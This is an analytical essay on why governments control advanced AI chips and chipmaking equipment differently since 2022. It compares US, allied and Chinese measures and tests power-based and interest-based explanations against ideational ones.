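# Ideas or material pressure: explaining why states control advanced chips differently

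## Chip export controls since 2022 and the differences to be explained

Export controls on advanced chips are government rules about who may buy the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines that make them. Some also cover who may rent such processors over the internet. The United States began the current round on 7 October 2022, when it cut China off from the best AI chips and from much of the equipment used to make them. Japan and the Netherlands restricted some chipmaking equipment in 2023, Germany did so in 2024, and South Korea had added no comparable controls by March 2025. China built its own control system and used it against American buyers. Some scholars explain the differences between these policies by power and economic interest, others by the ideas that officials hold about technology, threat and their own country's place in the world.

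### AI chips and the countries that make them

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on large amounts of data. This requires simple arithmetic repeated on an enormous scale. An ordinary processor handles a few calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally designed for video games, handles thousands in parallel. Most advanced AI chips are GPUs built for data centres, where operators link them by the thousand.

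The American rule of October 2022 defined such chips by two measurements. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, a chip needed a licence if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, the rule spared the processors in games consoles, which work alone. Nvidia, the leading American designer, easily got round the rule by slowing the links on its A100 and H100 chips and selling the results to China as the A800 and H800.

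In October 2023 the US government closed that route by dropping the link-speed test. It now scores chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800. The 2023 rule also covered chips scoring as low as 1,600 if their performance was high enough relative to their area.

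Memory matters too, because a fast processor sits idle until data reaches it. High-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips in layers beside the processor, raised the rate of data delivery from about 25 gigabytes per second to 3.35 terabytes per second, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024.

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia and AMD design the leading chips in the United States, using specialised software mostly from American firms. They send the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a survey of export control laws, reports that Taiwan's TSMC produces over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung together supplied 91 percent of high-bandwidth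 memory in 2023, and the American firm Micron supplied the rest.

The foundries in turn depend on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, and the German company Carl Zeiss makes their optics. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States sell machines for other stages. A step in a supply chain is a chokepoint when so few suppliers control it that a buyer they cut off has no substitute, and ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are the clearest example.

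China has large chip factories, but they trail the leaders. Engineers rank manufacturing processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer, denser chips. SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, reached mass production at 14 nanometres in 2022, eight years after Intel. A year later, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it used older deep ultraviolet ones and exposed each layer several times. China was still behind, but by less than the United States had assumed when it set its thresholds.

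### Why governments care about compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and advanced chips in data centres supply most of it. Developers have improved their models in large part by training bigger ones on more data, which takes more chips or more time. A developer with weaker chips can partly compensate by using more of them and paying for the extra electricity and engineering, so a chip threshold is an imperfect measure of what a buyer can do. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had been free to sell until October 2023, and Allen and Goldston describe the result as far beyond what financial analysts had expected from a Chinese firm.

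The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, makes the American military argument in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It argues that large amounts of compute could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and carry out cyber-espionage and disinformation. These claims are about what models could support, and the evidence about supercomputers is firmer. In 2015 the Commerce Department blocked Intel from supplying four Chinese organisations that worked on the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, which served research related to nuclear weapons. Shell companies kept buying the chips, and one of the four, the National University of Defense Technology, built new machines with them.

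China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to give the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, makes civilian and military customers even harder to separate. American officials gave this as a reason for restricting sales to the whole country.

### How an export control works

Most goods can be exported without anyone's permission. Under an export control, the seller needs a government permit, called a licence. A company that wants to ship a server full of AI chips first checks whether the item is on a control list and whether the licence requirement applies to the destination country. The American list, the Commerce Control List, gives each type of controlled item a code. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security created new codes for AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

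The company must also consider the end user, meaning whoever will finally have the goods. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations, including Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, that suppliers may provide with controlled goods only under licence. The list's main weakness is that it works by name. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium. The bureau did not list the new company, which was then free to resume work with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

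Finally, controls can depend on an item's end use. An unlisted item may still need a licence if the exporter knows it will serve a forbidden purpose. These "catch-all" rules used to concern weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 the United States added the production in China of advanced chips, which it defined as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, and storage chips with 128 or more layers. It also required American citizens and firms to obtain a licence before helping with such production, even if every machine and part was foreign.

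The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, so the requirement is close to a ban. Under "case-by-case" review, they consider each application without presuming either outcome.

US export controls would matter less if buyers could turn to suppliers abroad. The foreign direct product rule extends them to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the first Trump administration applied the rule to chips for Huawei. TSMC, which relies on American machines, stopped supplying the company, and Huawei's revenue fell by 23 percent between 2019 and 2021. The October 2022 controls extended the rule to advanced computing. Another expansion in December 2024 covered foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American-origin chip. Chips made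 with American machines count as American-origin, so Allen and Goldston conclude that practically every chip in the world qualifies.

Washington did not apply that last step to allies that had adopted similar controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement did not produce these controls

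Before 2022, governments mostly coordinated their export control lists through international bodies. The most relevant to chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom, the West's export control body during the Cold War. Its members, which do not include China, agree on a common list of arms and dual-use goods that each applies through its own law.

The United States could not have adopted the October 2022 controls through Wassenaar, because adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia. Members usually get one chance a year to add items, and an addition can take up to three years even when nobody objects. The founding document also rules out measures directed against any state or group of states, and the United States wanted to restrict China.

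Wassenaar members may control more than the common list requires. The Dutch government did so under Article 9 of the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation, which lets member states restrict unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Wassenaar's deadlock therefore explains why governments acted individually or in small groups, but not why some acted sooner or went further than others.

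### The main measures, October 2022 to December 2026

The dates for American measures up to September 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service, and those for most allied and Chinese measures up to March 2025 come from Allen and Goldston. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that the Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains. The remaining entries record public government announcements.

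| Government | Main measures |
|---|---|
| United States | Oct 2022: controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Oct 2023: wider chip thresholds. Dec 2024: controls on high-bandwidth memory; 140 additions to the Entity List. Jan 2025: AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme (withdrawal announced May 2025). Aug 2025: approval of Nvidia H20 sales to China. Dec 2025: president announces sales of the stronger H200. Nov 2026: rule on remote access to compute. |
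| Netherlands | Mar 2023: announces licences for advanced chipmaking equipment (in force Sept 2023). Sept 2024: adds older lithography machines. Apr 2025: adds measuring and testing equipment. June 2026: joins Pax Silica. |
| Japan | Mar 2023: announces licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment (in force July 2023). Sept 2024: adds technology for newer transistor designs. Jan 2025: announces 21 further items. |
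| Germany | July 2024: adds chipmaking items, including wafer inspection and etching equipment, to its national list. |
| South Korea | Aug 2024: amends its Foreign Trade Act to allow controls agreed outside the traditional international bodies. |
| Taiwan | Throughout: licences for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment sent to China. June 2025: adds Huawei and SMIC to its own entity list. |
| China | Dec 2024: unified dual-use regulation takes effect; ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. Jan 2025: 28 American companies added to its control list. Oct 2025: rare-earth controls that reach goods made abroad (suspended Nov 2025). |
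| European Union | Jan 2024: economic security package and white paper on export controls. Nov 2025: adds chipmaking equipment and advanced chips to the common EU list. |
| Gulf states | May 2025: the United Arab Emirates agrees with the United States on a large AI data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. |
| India | Mar 2024: cabinet approves the IndiaAI Mission, which funds shared access to AI chips. |
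| Malaysia | July 2025: requires permits for the export, transshipment and transit of American high-performance AI chips. |

### Five dimensions of difference, and compute policy

This section compares states' controls on five dimensions, because whether a state "joined" the American controls is too crude a measure. A government may act early but narrowly, or write a strict rule and then grant licenses generously.

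Timing is the easiest difference to observe. Japan's controls took effect nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls eleven months after. The delay let China import more chipmaking equipment. Its imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, and most of them came from the Netherlands and Japan.

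A policy's breadth is the range of goods, services and buyers it covers. The United States restricts chips, machines, components and the help its own citizens can give. The Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023 were lists of equipment. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal with the two countries would leave their citizens free to assist advanced Chinese factories. He added that it would include no equivalent of the Entity List and no controls aimed at China's own production of chipmaking equipment.

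The breadth of even one country's controls can be uncertain. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that its AI chip controls cover any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer is based. Trump administration officials disputed that the controls had ever had a gap.

Governments also differ in whether their rules name China. American rules do. In April 2023 the Dutch trade minister described her country's policy as "country-neutral", and her Japanese counterpart said that his government had no particular country in mind. German officials told Allen and Goldston that their controls apply in principle to every destination and that only sanctions can single out a state. Taiwan names China, but only for certain equipment. A rule's wording is weak evidence of its effect, because a licensing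 office can refuse Chinese applications under a neutral text, but it is better evidence of how a government wants to present its policy.

Legal form means the kind of instrument a state uses: a list of items, a list of buyers, an end-use rule, or a claim to jurisdiction over goods made abroad. As of March 2025, no American ally had a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, but China had written one into its 2024 regulation. Some states pursue similar ends outside export control law. South Korea, for example, uses a law against industrial leaks to require companies to seek approval before they export any of 76 "national core technologies".

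The last dimension, strictness of licensing and enforcement, is the hardest to compare because governments publish few of their licensing decisions. The US bureau has not published its annual reports on trade with China since 2022. The available evidence suggests wide variation, including within a single country over time. American officials began with a presumption of denial for advanced AI chips. But in August 2025 they approved sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial to its equipment controls. Enforcement budgets also differ. The American bureau received $222.4 million in fiscal year 2024, almost twice what Germany planned for its export control office in 2025.

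Export controls describe what sellers withhold. States that mainly buy chips are better described by their compute policy, meaning how they acquire or ration computing power. India's subsidised chips and the Abu Dhabi campus are ways of acquiring it. China both acquires and rations computing power. It has pressed Washington to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory, yet in September 2025 its internet regulator effectively blacklisted an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

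The United States limits how much computing power other countries can get. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen partner countries could have bought advanced chips freely. Most others, including India, Malaysia and the Gulf states, would have faced limits on total computing power, and license applications for exports to China and Russia would have faced a presumption of denial.

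The rule of November 2026 is narrower and deals with a route that earlier controls had left largely open, in which a Chinese company rents American chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as a way to keep firms from circumventing existing limits through such arrangements. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

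The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 such chips. Data centres that already serve these customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers that meet reporting conditions. The bureau sees a high risk that buyers in these five countries will pass chips on.

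### Two kinds of explanation

A dispute from late 2026 shows how the two kinds of explanation can start from the same facts. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones or face American restrictions. It would also bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026.

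A material explanation attributes policy to power, supply-chain position, dependence or economic interest. In the Dutch case, it would start with ASML's revenue from China and how much harm Washington could do to the company.

An ideational explanation attributes policy to beliefs, norms (shared standards of proper behaviour), identity (what a state's officials and public take the state to be) or discourse (the patterned language that gives an issue its meaning), when these cannot simply be inferred from material conditions. The minister's words would matter more in such an explanation, as an appeal to the norm that allies do not dictate each other's export rules.

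## Material explanations: power, supply-chain chokepoints and industrial interests

The three material arguments concern the balance of power between the United States and China, control over supply chains (such as Washington's hold over ASML), and industrial interests (such as ASML's sales to China). An outsider could in principle check them by measuring economic and military strength, supply-chain positions, and revenue, without reading officials' speeches. The arguments often lead to the same prediction, so cases where their predictions differ are the most useful for testing them.

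### Balance of power and relative gains

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known version of balance-of-power theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each must look after its own security. What a state can safely do depends mainly on how its capabilities compare with those of others. States that fall behind try to restore the balance, either by building up their own strength or by joining allies. Waltz also expected states to reduce their dependence on others for vital goods and to copy their rivals' successful methods. His theory does not assume that leaders are aggressive or dislike one another.

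Under these conditions, trade between rivals is a security problem even when both sides profit. Waltz argued that an insecure state has to ask "Who will gain more?", because its partner may later turn the larger gain into military power. This is the relative-gains argument. Joseph Grieco, another realist, wrote it as a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

The value of a deal to a state can be written as V − k(W − V), where V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose a sale of AI chips would gain the United States 10 and China 16. If k is 0.5, the deal is still worth 7 to Washington. If k is 2, it is worth −2, so Washington should block the sale even though it would make American companies richer.

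Grieco expected k to be higher towards adversaries than towards allies, which is one reason governments could differ. The Netherlands is not competing with China for military primacy, so its k should be low. Japan, as China's neighbour, should have a higher one. But nobody can observe k directly, and inferring it from a country's export controls in order to explain those same controls is circular. Balance-of-threat theory, in which states respond to perceived threats and not to power alone, is partly an attempt to solve this problem.

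The number of sellers also matters. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains have much less influence when many states are involved. If Washington forbids a sale and a Japanese company makes it instead, China gains as much as before and the United States loses its own gain from the sale. A state that worries about relative gains therefore needs either a monopoly or the cooperation of other suppliers.

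A leading state whose advantage is shrinking has a further reason to act soon, because it can do the most damage while it is still ahead. *Why the United States Is Losing the Tech War With China* (Evers, 2024) describes American policy as a preventive economic war to stop China from becoming an equal competitor. For years, Evers writes, Washington restricted only the most advanced chips with possible military uses and trusted American companies to out-innovate Chinese ones. That confidence weakened after China released its "Made in China" industrial strategy in 2015 and appeared to be growing faster than expected. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Mastanduno, 2025), which compares the present controls with those of the Cold War, similarly links the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei to China's growing military threat in Asia.

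Evers also thinks the policy will fail, because denial gives China a stronger reason to build its own industry. Chinese progress since 2022 does not count against his claim that the motive is preventive, because a declining leader can act preventively and still lose.

Realists disagree about whether denial is wise. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, an article in the *Journal of Chinese Political Science*, models the American controls as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and plans for the other's best reply. In the model, Washington uses its lead in chips to force China into costly choices. Offensive realists, who hold that great powers seek as much power as they safely can, differ over such a strategy. According to a note in the article, John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, would consider it long overdue, while Dong Jung Kim, reasoning from the same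 theory, considers it misplaced. If the theory's premise supports both denial and restraint, something else must determine which one a state chooses.

### How weaponised interdependence works

Balance-of-power theory explains why Washington would want to cut China off, but not how it could, since no country makes advanced chips alone. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) addresses that question with the concept in its title, a state's use of its jurisdiction over central points in economic networks to watch or exclude others.

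Farrell and Newman argue that a few hubs end up with most of the connections in global networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks or factories, and the ties between them. Newcomers prefer to connect to nodes that already have many ties, many services become more valuable as more people use them, and the firms at the centre learn faster than those at the edge. A firm that wants to leave can do little unless others leave with it. Liberal scholars, notably Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, had expected global networks to develop many centres and become less lopsided over time.

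Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It served 22 countries in 1977 and more than 200 by 2016. The banks that founded it wanted a faster and safer replacement for telex. They did not intend to build a tool for coercion, but a bank excluded from SWIFT today struggles to do business abroad.

A government can use a hub only if it has physical or legal authority over it. Most hubs are in rich countries, and the United States has an unusually large number. Where a few governments share control, they may have to work together.

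Besides jurisdiction over a hub, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. SWIFT's headquarters are in the European Union, but the EU's powers over finance were so fragmented that it could use SWIFT against others only when its members agreed unanimously on sanctions. The United States had a specialised sanctions office in its Treasury and strong legal powers over foreign banks. Domestic norms can also prevent a government from using a hub. For example, European privacy law limits the data that internet providers may store, and therefore what European governments can learn from them.

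A state that meets these conditions can exploit two effects. The "panopticon effect", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few observers can watch everyone, lets the state collect information that passes through the hub. The "chokepoint effect" lets it punish rivals for using the hub or exclude them from it, and chip controls rely mostly on exclusion.

The two effects do not always occur together. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American intelligence agencies collected enormous amounts of data from the internet companies and cables on US territory. Washington did not use the same position to cut other countries off from the internet. According to Farrell and Newman, this was because it lacked the legal means to make technology companies do so and because several administrations believed that open networks served American interests better.

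That second reason, a belief in open networks, is an idea rather than a material condition like hubs or jurisdiction, which makes it harder to call weaponised interdependence a purely material explanation. Farrell and Newman's framework can accommodate a government that controls a hub, has the legal power to use it and holds back on principle, but ideas explain the restraint.

### Chips as four connected networks

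Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only in passing. In *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Beaumier and Cartwright (2024) apply Farrell and Newman's argument to chips. They begin with trade figures that suggest the United States should have had little power over other countries. In 2019 it accounted for just 13 percent of world trade in assembled chips, while China was a party to 53 percent.

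Beaumier and Cartwright divide the industry into four networks: design, materials, production equipment and assembled chips. In each they measure a country's "strength centrality", which is the sum of its ties to all other countries, weighted by size:

Sᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢⱼ

For the three networks of physical goods, xᵢⱼ is the value of trade between countries i and j in 2019. For design, it is the number of times patents from one country cite patents from another. Exports and imports count separately, since a large exporter may have leverage and a large importer may be vulnerable.

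No country is central in all four networks. China is the largest exporter of silicon, but most of it is low-grade, and China buys the purified material back from countries such as Germany and South Korea. Japan, the United States and the Netherlands lead in equipment. Taiwan and South Korea export the most chips. The United States dominates design. Companies elsewhere cite its patents almost three times as often as those of Japan, the next country, and American firms hold over 95 percent of the market for chip-design software. Patent citations are an imperfect measure because they miss trade secrets and practical know-how, but the software figures support the same conclusion.

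Washington's power comes from using one network to control another, which Beaumier and Cartwright call "cross-network weaponization". Their main case is Huawei. The Trump administration put the company on the Entity List in 2019, but Huawei kept buying chips from foundries in Taiwan and South Korea. Washington stopped these sales only in August 2020, when it used the foreign direct product rule to exploit the foundries' reliance on American software and tools. Huawei's chairman put the cost at about $30 billion a year.

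This is good evidence that legal instruments matter, because the target and America's position in the industry hardly changed between the two attempts. It is weaker evidence about why governments adopt controls, since a state may have an effective tool for years before it decides to use it.

A dominant market share creates a chokepoint only if buyers cannot find or build a substitute before their stocks run out, as Japan's dispute with South Korea shows. In July 2019 Japan tightened licensing for three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed, apparently in response to Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour. Japan produced about 70 percent of the world's hydrogen fluoride for chipmaking and 90 percent of the other two. South Korea bought more hydrogen fluoride from China, found photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) in Belgium and expanded its own production. Some Japanese firms moved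 production abroad to get round the rules. By 2021 South Korea's chip exports were only 1.2 percent below their 2018 level.

For AI chips, the 13 percent figure understates America's direct influence. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates Nvidia's share of the market at 80 to 95 percent. Washington can by itself forbid Nvidia from selling a chip, but it needs foreign help, or a credible threat, to stop China from making a replacement.

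Malkin and He (2024), in *The geoeconomics of global semiconductor value chains*, distinguish three sources of American power: the position of its firms, the reach of its law and its alliances. They also examine how American and Chinese companies may limit Washington's use of that power. The alliances can also constrain Washington, because allied firms control hubs of their own. Washington can threaten these firms, but it also needs their products. Bai, in *Transmitting Weaponized Interdependence*, studies this problem in South Korea, where American measures against China depend on memory producers that are themselves critical suppliers. In Europe, ASML's machines rely on light sources from the German company TRUMPF and optics from Zeiss, according to War on the Rocks, an American defence website.

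### When a good is strategic, and when firms go along

Most valuable exports do not attract this kind of attention. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a rule for identifying the ones that should. They complain that people often use the word "strategic" loosely, or to promote their own projects, and define it as a product of three factors:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

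Importance is the good's military or economic value. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the buyer and seller. ASML, for example, earns money from a machine it sells to a Chinese factory but does not pay for any military advantage China gets from the chips. Nationalisation is the degree to which these wider effects go to one nation at the expense of its rivals, instead of spreading to everyone. The term does not refer to public ownership here. Because the factors multiply, a good that scores close to zero on any one of them is not strategic, even if it scores high on the others.

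Ding and Dafoe describe three ways a good can become strategic. The cumulative logic applies when early leaders pull further ahead because experience and scale keep competitors out. The infrastructure logic applies to technologies whose benefits spread across a whole economy. The dependency logic applies when a country relies on a few foreign suppliers it cannot quickly replace. Integrated circuits are one of their examples of dependency.

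China has reason to treat chips as strategic because others can withhold them, which favours subsidies, stockpiles and domestic factories. The United States can regard the same chips as strategic because it wants to preserve a lead, which favours restrictions on sales. For the Netherlands, ASML is important and its sales have externalities, but much of the military cost of Chinese progress would fall on the United States and its Asian allies. The third factor in Ding and Dafoe's formula is therefore smaller for the Netherlands than for the United States. However, the formula describes what governments should do, and officials can misjudge every term in it.

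Even a good that scores highly may be hard to control if its makers object. The industrial-interest argument is that a ban imposes large losses on a few companies, while its security benefits are shared by the whole population. The companies therefore have more reason to organise than the public does, and they know more than officials about what they sell and who could replace them. Governments weigh the lost revenue, jobs and research spending against the benefits of control.

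*Wars without Gun Smoke* (Chen and Evers, 2023) connects this argument to the rivalry between rising and declining powers. "High-value" firms, which do knowledge-intensive work such as design, tend to be in the dominant state and to oppose its economic warfare because they lose sales. "Low-value" firms, which do work such as assembly, tend to be in the rising state. They cooperate with their government because its industrial policy can help them move into more profitable work.

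Besides Nvidia's redesigned chips for China, Evers cites the recent cases of Applied Materials, which allegedly shipped equipment to SMIC through South Korea, and KLA, which planned to "de-Americanize" its operations if the rules became stricter. For China, he reports $30 billion in initial funding from the city of Guangzhou and another $143 billion in subsidies and tax credits that Beijing had ready.

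The examples support the claim about American firms, but they do not show that those firms got the policies they wanted. Washington adopted its broadest controls in 2022 even though American chip companies stood to lose a great deal. Wilse-Samson, in *High Technology Competition*, puts the share of American chipmakers' revenue from Chinese customers at 30 to 40 percent, a figure from the industry's own trade association. Business opposition may do more to shape the details of a control, or its later relaxation, than to prevent it. Nvidia's lobbying in 2025 is the obvious case to examine.

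Chen and Evers's division also fits China imperfectly. A Chinese toolmaker gains when American machines disappear from the market, but a Chinese AI company that needs Nvidia's chips does not. Their argument predicts that the toolmaker will cooperate, but it is much less useful for predicting what the AI company will do.

Industry can even favour controls, provided they apply to its competitors. After the Huawei listing of 2019, the American Semiconductor Industry Association complained to the Trump administration that foreign firms could still make the sales its members had lost. The association was arguing for lifting the restriction, but the same complaint could equally support extending it to foreign firms.

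### Predictions from lithography, etching and memory

Suppose Washington wants to prevent China from producing its own AI chips. Three of the things a Chinese producer needs are lithography machines, etching tools, which remove material to leave the circuit pattern, and high-bandwidth memory. A simple condition helps to compare what each supplier government should do. It adopts a control if:

B + C > L

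B is the security benefit a government gets from chip controls, C is the penalty Washington would impose if that government refused to adopt them, and L is the loss to the government's own industry, including any Chinese retaliation. Balance-of-power arguments are mainly about B, weaponised interdependence is mainly about C, and industrial interests determine L. C is zero for the United States.

The Dutch company ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. According to Beaumier and Cartwright, its only competitor in equipment for printing features smaller than 90 nanometres is Nikon of Japan. China can do little if the Dutch and Japanese governments both refuse to allow exports. American jurisdiction over machines with American content gives Washington potentially large leverage over the Dutch, but Washington cannot ruin ASML without also hurting TSMC and Intel, which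 need its machines.

The Dutch L has changed considerably. China provided 42 percent of ASML's system sales in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 47 percent a year earlier, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China* (2025). But The Edge Singapore reported that the share was only 27 percent in a quarter between those two, so no single quarter is a reliable guide. In October 2025 ASML (2025) predicted a significant fall in Chinese sales in 2026 but no fall in total sales. By July ASML (2026) expected total sales of between €43 billion and €45 billion for the year. If China provides about 20 percent of that, ASML's Chinese revenue is around €9 billion. This is a fair upper limit on the sales a new control would cost ASML in a year, and the loss would normally be smaller because the control would not cover every product.

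Etching is more competitive. Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States compete with Tokyo Electron of Japan, so a ban by only one government would shift business to the other country's firms. Trade data for all chipmaking equipment show the same interdependence. Beaumier and Cartwright calculate that Japan and the United States together supplied 45 percent of China's imports in 2019 and the Netherlands another 7 percent. These figures are old and use broad customs categories, but they predate the controls they help to explain.

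Japan's L should be large. Park (2026) reports in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that Japanese policymakers and executives worried about Chinese retaliation and about firms that rely heavily on Chinese customers. He argues that Washington must offset such uneven costs if it wants allied controls to last. Washington can raise C with threats or lower L with compensation.

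High-bandwidth memory comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, so an American ban on Micron's sales alone would achieve very little. But the Korean companies use American technology, so the United States can restrict their sales under the foreign direct product rule without any new Korean law. The South Korean government therefore has little reason to legislate. It has a strong reason to ask for exemptions, because China imported more chips in 2019 than the next five importers combined.

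The table applies this reasoning to the other governments. Its entries are inferences from the three arguments, and where the theorists made no prediction about a country, another reader might infer something different.

| Government | Balance of power | Weaponised interdependence | Industrial interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Denies China technology as the gap narrows, whichever party governs | Acts alone where its own firms are the hub; presses allies where theirs are | Spares profitable products; relaxes rules when major firms stand to lose |
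| Netherlands | Acts mainly to keep American protection, with little fear of Chinese gains | Follows American pressure, but bargains with ASML's monopoly | Controls as few machines as possible; objects less as China's share of sales falls |
| Japan | Acts earlier and more broadly than European states | Follows American pressure | Delays, spares older tools and wants equal limits on American rivals |
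| South Korea | Leans towards its American protector | Leaves enforcement to American rules that already bind its firms | Avoids controls of its own and seeks exemptions |
| Taiwan | Restricts China early, as a much weaker neighbour | Complies through TSMC, which needs American tools | Protects sales of less advanced products |
| Germany | Behaves much like the Netherlands | Moves once larger suppliers have moved | Depends on its firms' sales to China and on their domestic customers' business there |
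| China | Builds its own industry with or without American controls | Speeds up after each denial; restricts materials that it dominates | Chipmakers support self-reliance; companies that need foreign chips resist it |
| States that mainly buy chips | Align with a protector or play the great powers against each other | Accept American conditions, because they control no hub | Favour whatever rules bring the most compute |

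American pressure and Dutch fear of China would both lead to Dutch controls, so the controls alone are weak evidence for either explanation. The fall in ASML's dependence on China is a better test. If lost revenue drives Dutch policy, Dutch objections to American demands should have softened in 2026. If they hardened, that would count against the industrial explanation, unless the government cares about ASML's total revenue from China, which is still large, rather than China's share of its revenue.

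China's behavior before the United States cut off supplies is important for distinguishing between two explanations. Waltz's theory implies that a rising power would seek self-reliance anyway, while Farrell and Newman place more weight on the response to coercion. They note that America's decision to exclude the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its supply chains appeared to make Beijing seriously reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Beaumier and Cartwright's data also suggest that China would retaliate with materials it can both extract and refine, rather than with low-grade silicon, which other countries can mine themselves.

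Many of the policies came before these predictions, so a match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Comparing countries, and comparing one country's policies over time, tests the predictions better than checking whether a single policy fits them.

### The objection that structure does not fix policy

Critics of material explanations object that structure rarely determines when a government acts or how far it goes. The United States had led the world in chip design for decades, and in 2020 it showed that it could stop foreign foundries from supplying a Chinese company, but it did not apply similar controls to advanced computing in China as a whole until October 2022. The breadth of the controls is just as hard to explain this way. No measure of Chinese power yields a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second, and the balance of power did not change enough in 2025 to explain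 why American officials restricted the H20 and then approved it.

A structuralist can reply that the theory was never meant to answer such questions. Waltz insisted that a theory of international politics is not a theory of foreign policy. He compared it with the economic theory of markets, which explains the pressures on all firms but not each manager's decisions. Structure rewards some choices and punishes others, and governments may ignore it for a while, but they suffer for it. Farrell and Newman similarly write that their arguments "do not provide precise predictions" of rivals' strategies, only an account of how institutions and network positions shape them.

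The reply has some force, because a theory can be informative, and can risk being wrong, without predicting when a rule takes effect. Weaponised interdependence would be seriously undermined if a country with no important supplier, and no influence over countries that had one, cut China off from advanced chips. Balance-of-power theory would look weak if the United States sold China its best chips and machines for many years while China overtook it.

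But this reply also weakens the material explanation, because if the same structure allows both a near-ban on AI chips and their sale for a 15 percent cut of the proceeds, it cannot explain the move from one to the other. An account of why states control chips differently has to explain such choices. Scholars bring perceptions back in even when they try to model power formally. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, for example, uses Robert Jervis's work on misperception to deal with uncertainty about the security benefits of chip alliances.

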